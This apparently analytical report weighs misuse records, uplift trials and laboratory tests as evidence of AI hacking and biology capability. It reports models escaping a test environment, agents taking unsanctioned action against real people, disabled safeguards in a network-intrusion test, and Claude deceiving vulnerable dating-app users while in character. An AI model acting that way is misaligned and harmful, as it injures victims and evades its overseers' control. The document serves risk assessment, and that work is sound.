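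Experiments can also exaggerate uplift by excluding substitutes that a criminal without AI could use. Volunteers without AI had to complete the set challenges, whereas a ransomware seller without AI could have used a leaked builder or paid a programmer. Hong and colleagues did not even let participants post questions on a forum, so that outside help would not affect the results.

The models also differ, since all five that RAND named were released after the seller first advertised in January 2025, although the seller may have used one of them later. A larger difference in the case of GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations, is that RAND's volunteers had chatbots rather than agents.

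In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a model's abilities are only part of the risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt it and what harm they can do with it. A trial gives participants a model, so it doesn't test whether they would choose to use one. In the real world, some criminals would not bother to use one, and others would not trust a company that might report them.

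Trial results are easier to apply to a population than to one person, provided the effects within each skill group stay the same. If 90% of real attackers were novices and 10% were technical, the RAND estimates would give an average gain of 16.7 points on the easiest chain. If only 20% were novices, the gain would be 7.6 points. This calculation corrects for the mix of skills but not for differences in time, motive or available tools.

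An investigator can still use trials to check a claim about a particular case. If nearly all novices in a realistic trial failed to write working ransomware without AI, Anthropic's judgement about the seller would be more believable. If many succeeded after a few weeks, the company would need stronger evidence that this seller could not.

### What a better study would need

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard way to measure how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. They recommend comparing people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Those without AI should have the ordinary tools available to them, such as search engines. The main measure is a ratio:

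U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A U of 1 means no uplift, and a U of 5 means that people performed five times as well with AI as without it. Testing the AI alone shows whether the person contributed anything. If an agent completes every task by itself, U may be very high even though the human did little more than start it. RAND tested people with and without chatbots in its trial, then tested agents nearly alone in the follow-up. Because the follow-up used newer models, it can't show whether the volunteers achieved less with their chatbots than those chatbots could have achieved alone.

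If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, but it can also happen by chance when success is rare. For example, if the true success rate is 1% both with and without AI, a trial with 78 people in one group and 79 in the other has about a one in four chance of producing an infinite U. The warning should therefore also require a minimum number of successes or a repeat of the trial.

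The framework also sets a higher standard for claims of safety. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be worrying, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Before calling a model harmless, they should show that any effect is probably smaller than that limit. The laboratory trial in biology, whose confidence interval reached 2.62, would pass this last test if the limit were a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues use, but not if it were a doubling.

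Researchers can't ethically have volunteers attack real victims, so they need harmless tasks that predict performance on harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on one task predict results on similar tasks, before applying those results to less similar tasks. They suggest that, at a minimum, the prediction should explain more than 25% of the variation. A task could meet this standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained, so it would be a weak basis for a claim about one criminal.

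A study based on the ransomware seller's case could recruit people with similar experience and give them several months to build a harmless program of comparable difficulty. One group would use a particular model, another would use a rival model, and a third would have no AI but could use existing code, tutorials and paid help. To test whether AI attracts new people, the researchers could let participants choose between this project and other paid work, then compare how many in each group chose the project. They would still need separate evidence about buyers and victims.

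Such a study would take so long that the models it tested would be old by the time it finished. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting it for new models. This could replace some of the judgement in the cyber risk models with data, but there are few trials to learn from. Of the nine earlier evaluations they list, four did not give a sample size. The reported values of U ranged from 0.94 to 2.5, on tasks often quite different from each other.

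## Why records of use are weak evidence of capability

*Capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions, such as a particular set of tools, a time limit and a number of attempts. Uplift also depends on who is using the model and what that person could have done instead. Misuse reports are weak evidence of capability, though readers often treat them as a guide to it. Readers can't safely conclude that a model is poor at hacking because criminals mostly use it to polish their emails, or that it is very good at hacking because it carried out most of a break-in.

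### Capability without uplift, and uplift without capability

Suppose an expert intruder has a model write a program that exploits an obscure flaw. The model takes an hour, and he would have needed an afternoon. Few people could have written the program, so the model has shown considerable capability, but it has saved him only an afternoon's work. Now suppose a novice has spent a week failing to start a leaked ransomware builder. He pastes the error message into a chatbot, which tells him that a file is in the wrong folder, and the next day he attacks a dental practice. The chatbot's advice was simple, but without it there might have been no attack.

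In a dating scam described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI probably gave large uplift on an easy task. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Flirting by text is easy for a language model, but if a hired worker could handle 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to handle that many. It still recruited real people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

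Compared with another company's model instead of hired workers, Claude's uplift may have been close to zero, although its capability would be no different.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
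|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do the task at all? | Experts try to make it do the task | They may fail only because they missed the right prompt or tool |
| Performance | How well, reliably and cheaply can it do the task? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparisons with other tools | Results may not hold in real conditions |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this in practice? | Company monitoring, journalism, incident databases | People hide their misuse |

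Plausibility and performance mainly concern the system, while observed use concerns what people do with it. To assess observed use, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking who used the system, for what and how often. They imagine researchers who fear that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a chemical weapon, but then find terrorists using it to plan the timing and location of an attack. The researchers should revise their view of the threat, but they still would not know whether the chatbot could have designed the weapon.

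A misuse case can show that something is plausible. For example, if logs show that a model wrote a working exploit, it can write at least one with that user's help. But no number of unimpressive cases can show that a model is unable to do something, because users may never have asked it to.

Even deliberate attempts to find out what a model can do may miss an ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and cite a study in which telling a model to take a deep breath improved its results. Testers can reduce the problem by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. If it still fails, they can be more confident that it lacks the ability. Criminals rarely make such a thorough attempt, so their results may not show the most a model can do.

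Goldstein and Sastry count comparisons with other tools as evidence of performance. This makes sense for predicting whether criminals will choose to use a system, but it groups capability and uplift together.

### How records of use overstate capability

An expert may do the hardest part of a task before prompting the model. He might find the function that contains a flaw, then ask the model to write the exploit. A novice might give the model the whole program and ask whether it can be exploited. A published summary could describe both as "using AI to develop an exploit", though the second request demands far more of the model.

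An attack's success may also depend on software other than the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that the real source of risk is the full system: the model, its tools, its autonomy and the surrounding software that keeps it working. That is a sensible way to assess an attacker, but it means that a successful attack doesn't show what the model can do alone. An ordinary scanner, for example, may have found the vulnerability before the model read the scan results.

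Repeated attempts make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A report of the incident will probably describe the success and may not count the failures. The uncounted failures matter a great deal when each one might alert the victim, but less when the attacker can keep trying without consequence.

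Counts of what users asked for have a similar weakness. In a case involving software for suppressing air defences, Anthropic warns that its topic counts show what the user focused on, not what they achieved.

### How records of use understate capability

Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, do not appear in any of the hacking cases Anthropic has reported. Across all seven kinds of misuse in its September report, the only case involving models of this class was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). The lack of recorded hacking cases is weak evidence that Mythos would be useless to hackers.

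A more capable model can have a shorter record of misuse. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Yet Opus models appear in Anthropic's hacking cases, and the weaker models have the longer record of misuse. The most likely reason is access, because Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public and says its safeguards greatly reduce the help the model can give with harmful hacking.

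Better safeguards can make recorded misuse fall even as capability rises. When OpenAI tested its models with requests meant to get round their restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attackers sent the same requests to both models, Astra would let through about a fifth as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra was better at hacking, with a success rate of 59% on complete attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

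Attackers may choose weaker models to avoid being watched. In 2025, open models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the best closed models in AISI's internal hacking tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in capability. An attack that uses an open model may therefore reveal little about what the leading models can do.

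One example is LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. It sent plain-language instructions to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the model turned them into commands for the infected computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the researcher Gianpaolo Russo called the operation "fairly primitive" because its human operators had scripted all the control and left the model only low-level work. His team had built an almost identical prototype in its laboratory. Because APT28 used the model only for the simple work it wanted to try, LameHug doesn't show the limit of what models could do in 2025.

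The most careful users may not appear in the records. Some services use Claude under arrangements where nobody stores the conversations, so Anthropic has much less to investigate afterwards.

Finally, attackers may be slow to adopt abilities they don't need. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money and won't do extra work unless forced to. If flaws that are years old still get them into networks, they have little reason to ask a model for new ones. Sanabria also wrote that he had seen no increase in the use of unknown flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Google's figures for August 2026, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job for them.

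### The UK test of a hardened network

The strongest recent evidence of hacking capability comes from a test, not from a record of criminal use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The models had to find their own route because AISI had not planted one.

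The models started on a networked computer, with no login details for the network and no internet access. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account, which would give them control of the division's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave them only this objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

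| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Results this consistent are unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 75%, it would win 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of the model's chances against a different one.

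Several conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking, so *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. A mistake in the network's router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated security software, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards.

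The network also had no employees for the models to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit, which could have made the task harder than attacking a real company. AISI noted that more money, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

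Real-world attacks showed little sign of what AISI found. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the attackers may have used weaker models or may not have needed original research.

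The same article describes an attack that disrupted some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not identified the tools or explained how the attackers used them, so the attack is not evidence of what any particular model can do, even though it came in the same week as AISI's result.

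### The objection that laboratory tests miss real-world risk

A sceptic could reply that only attacks on real victims count as evidence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that a model's abilities are only part of the risk supports this view. To repeat AISI's result against a real company, an attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, gain a first foothold and avoid an active security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

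Experts can also be wrong about how people will use a technology. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Tests of the code could not have revealed the analysts' mistake, which was about who would use it and why.

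The sceptic is right that a test score is not a forecast of harm, but that doesn't make records of use a better measure of capability. Records are good evidence of attackers' goals, their choice of victims and the defences that stop them, which laboratory tests often leave out. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. If so, records of whom they attacked should stay useful for longer than records of how well their models performed.

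Researchers can sometimes test performance in real conditions without waiting for criminals to misuse AI. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators replied to the AI letters only a few percent less often, which suggested that someone could use AI to fake public opinion. Security teams could also let a model attack their own company, with permission, while their colleagues tried to stop it. No such experiment would be ethical for biological weapons, so researchers have to rely on safer substitutes.

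### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company says it knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Subject | What Claude did | What this shows about capability |
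|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal on the chikungunya virus | Filters blocked the original requests; Claude later edited research documents and wrote code for the platform the researchers used | Almost nothing about biology |
| Avian influenza research | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Something about two older, weaker models |
| Grant proposal on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour | Fast work on a specialist document of unknown quality |
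| Venom molecules | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Little, without results from testing the designs |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports | Little, for the same reason |

All this work could have had legitimate purposes. Research on how a virus spreads can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and the venom project's stated aim was to find new medicines. Some circumstances were more suspicious. The chikungunya work was due to take place at a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in official progress reports vague. Several users also hid their locations, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has an obvious reason to do that even for harmless work.

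Asking the scientists might not establish the purpose of their research either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their research was basic or defensive.

The influenza case is the one most likely to mislead readers about capability. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic judged that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". But the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company's filters had kept this work off its stronger models. The case therefore doesn't show that Claude could do no more than clerical work in virology.

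Anthropic read the conversations closely, but it also based its verdict partly on its existing view that neither model could perform expert-level biology research. Citing the verdict as proof that the models are weak at biology would therefore be circular.

The word "clerical" is also surprising, because coming up with a study and designing it are normally a scientist's work. Anthropic may mean that Claude's ideas were routine or that the researcher already had them. But if Opus 5 had produced the same text, an investigator who knew its reputation might have called it research assistance.

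Anthropic could reduce this problem by removing the model's name from a sample of the conversations and asking outside virologists, under suitable security, to grade the help. The virologists could compare it with a competent doctoral student's advice on the same questions. Their grades would measure the quality of the answers without depending on the model's earlier test scores.

The orthopoxvirus case seems to show more capability, since Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The uplift may still have been small, because the application was for a laboratory with specialist facilities, whose scientists could presumably have written one themselves in a few weeks. Anthropic does not report whether experts thought the application was good or whether anyone funded it.

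Anthropic did not rely on these cases when it decided how strictly to protect its models. Tests had shown that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. When tests could no longer show this for its newer models, it released Fable 5 with stronger restrictions rather than wait for a clear case of misuse, which would have come only after the harm had begun.

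### When a case is strong evidence of capability

Some misuse cases do provide good evidence of capability. For that, the logs must record the model doing the difficult part with little human input. Someone must also confirm that the result was real, since a model's output may describe a success that never happened. The evidence is much stronger if other people can give the same model the same task and get the same result.

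One of Anthropic's criminal cases meets part of this standard. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. The case is good evidence that agents can keep a large data theft going with little supervision, but weaker evidence that they can solve hard security problems, because the attackers already had a foothold and Anthropic describes the methods in its cases as familiar.

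The flaw-hunting programme of the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 is stronger evidence of difficult work, since it ran unattended and the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws it found. Outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or how much guidance the group had built into its instructions. Anthropic could test how much these factors mattered by running a fresh copy of the model 20 times on the same software with a one-sentence goal. If it found a serious flaw in 15 runs, the group's expertise would matter little. If it found none, the original success probably depended on the group's instructions or on many more attempts.

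OpenAI defines a dangerous model by what it can do. It rates a model "Critical" for hacking if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A single misuse case could hardly establish the first of these abilities, because it rarely covers many systems and usually involves a person. OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra while the model was still unreleased, when there could be no record of public misuse.

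Tests also need to cover more than one kind of task. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's network every time it finished a run, but it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, so either result alone would be misleading.

### What AI-run intrusions show about autonomous AI

People also cite AI-run intrusions in debates about whether an AI system might cause serious harm by acting without instructions or against them. Misuse cases provide evidence of some of the abilities such a system would need. Two attackers, for example, automated tasks that an AI acting alone might also carry out. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involved. Another attacker, GTG-50020, automatically switched to victims' AI accounts after stealing the keys, which gave it computing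 power at their expense.

But people had designed these systems, and the cases don't show that a model would have combined the pieces unprompted. Anthropic notes that humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. AISI's test removes some of this doubt because the models planned the whole attack themselves, though the institute chose the target and the goal.

Records of intrusions are even weaker evidence of whether a model has harmful aims of its own. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing, so its cooperation is not evidence that it wanted to help spies. An equally capable model with no interest in hacking would have left much the same logs if it had believed the same story.

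Records of use do show which harmful requests models will carry out. In a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke security action against them, but helped with much of the rest of the operation. In the dating scam, Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including with people who had disclosed serious illness or distress. That is a serious failure to refuse, but following a harmful instruction is very different from pursuing a harmful aim that nobody has suggested.

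Incidents in which no person chose the victim are more relevant. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into a live network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a hacking test.

These incidents show that an AI system can cause harm its operators did not ask for. They don't show whether the system was pursuing an aim of its own or going too far to complete its task. The distinction affects what developers should fix, though it may matter little to the victim. Developers could investigate by repeating the test with different goals. If the model broke out only when doing so helped it complete the task, excessive persistence would be a good explanation. If it also broke out when escape didn't help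 with the task, an aim of its own would become more plausible.
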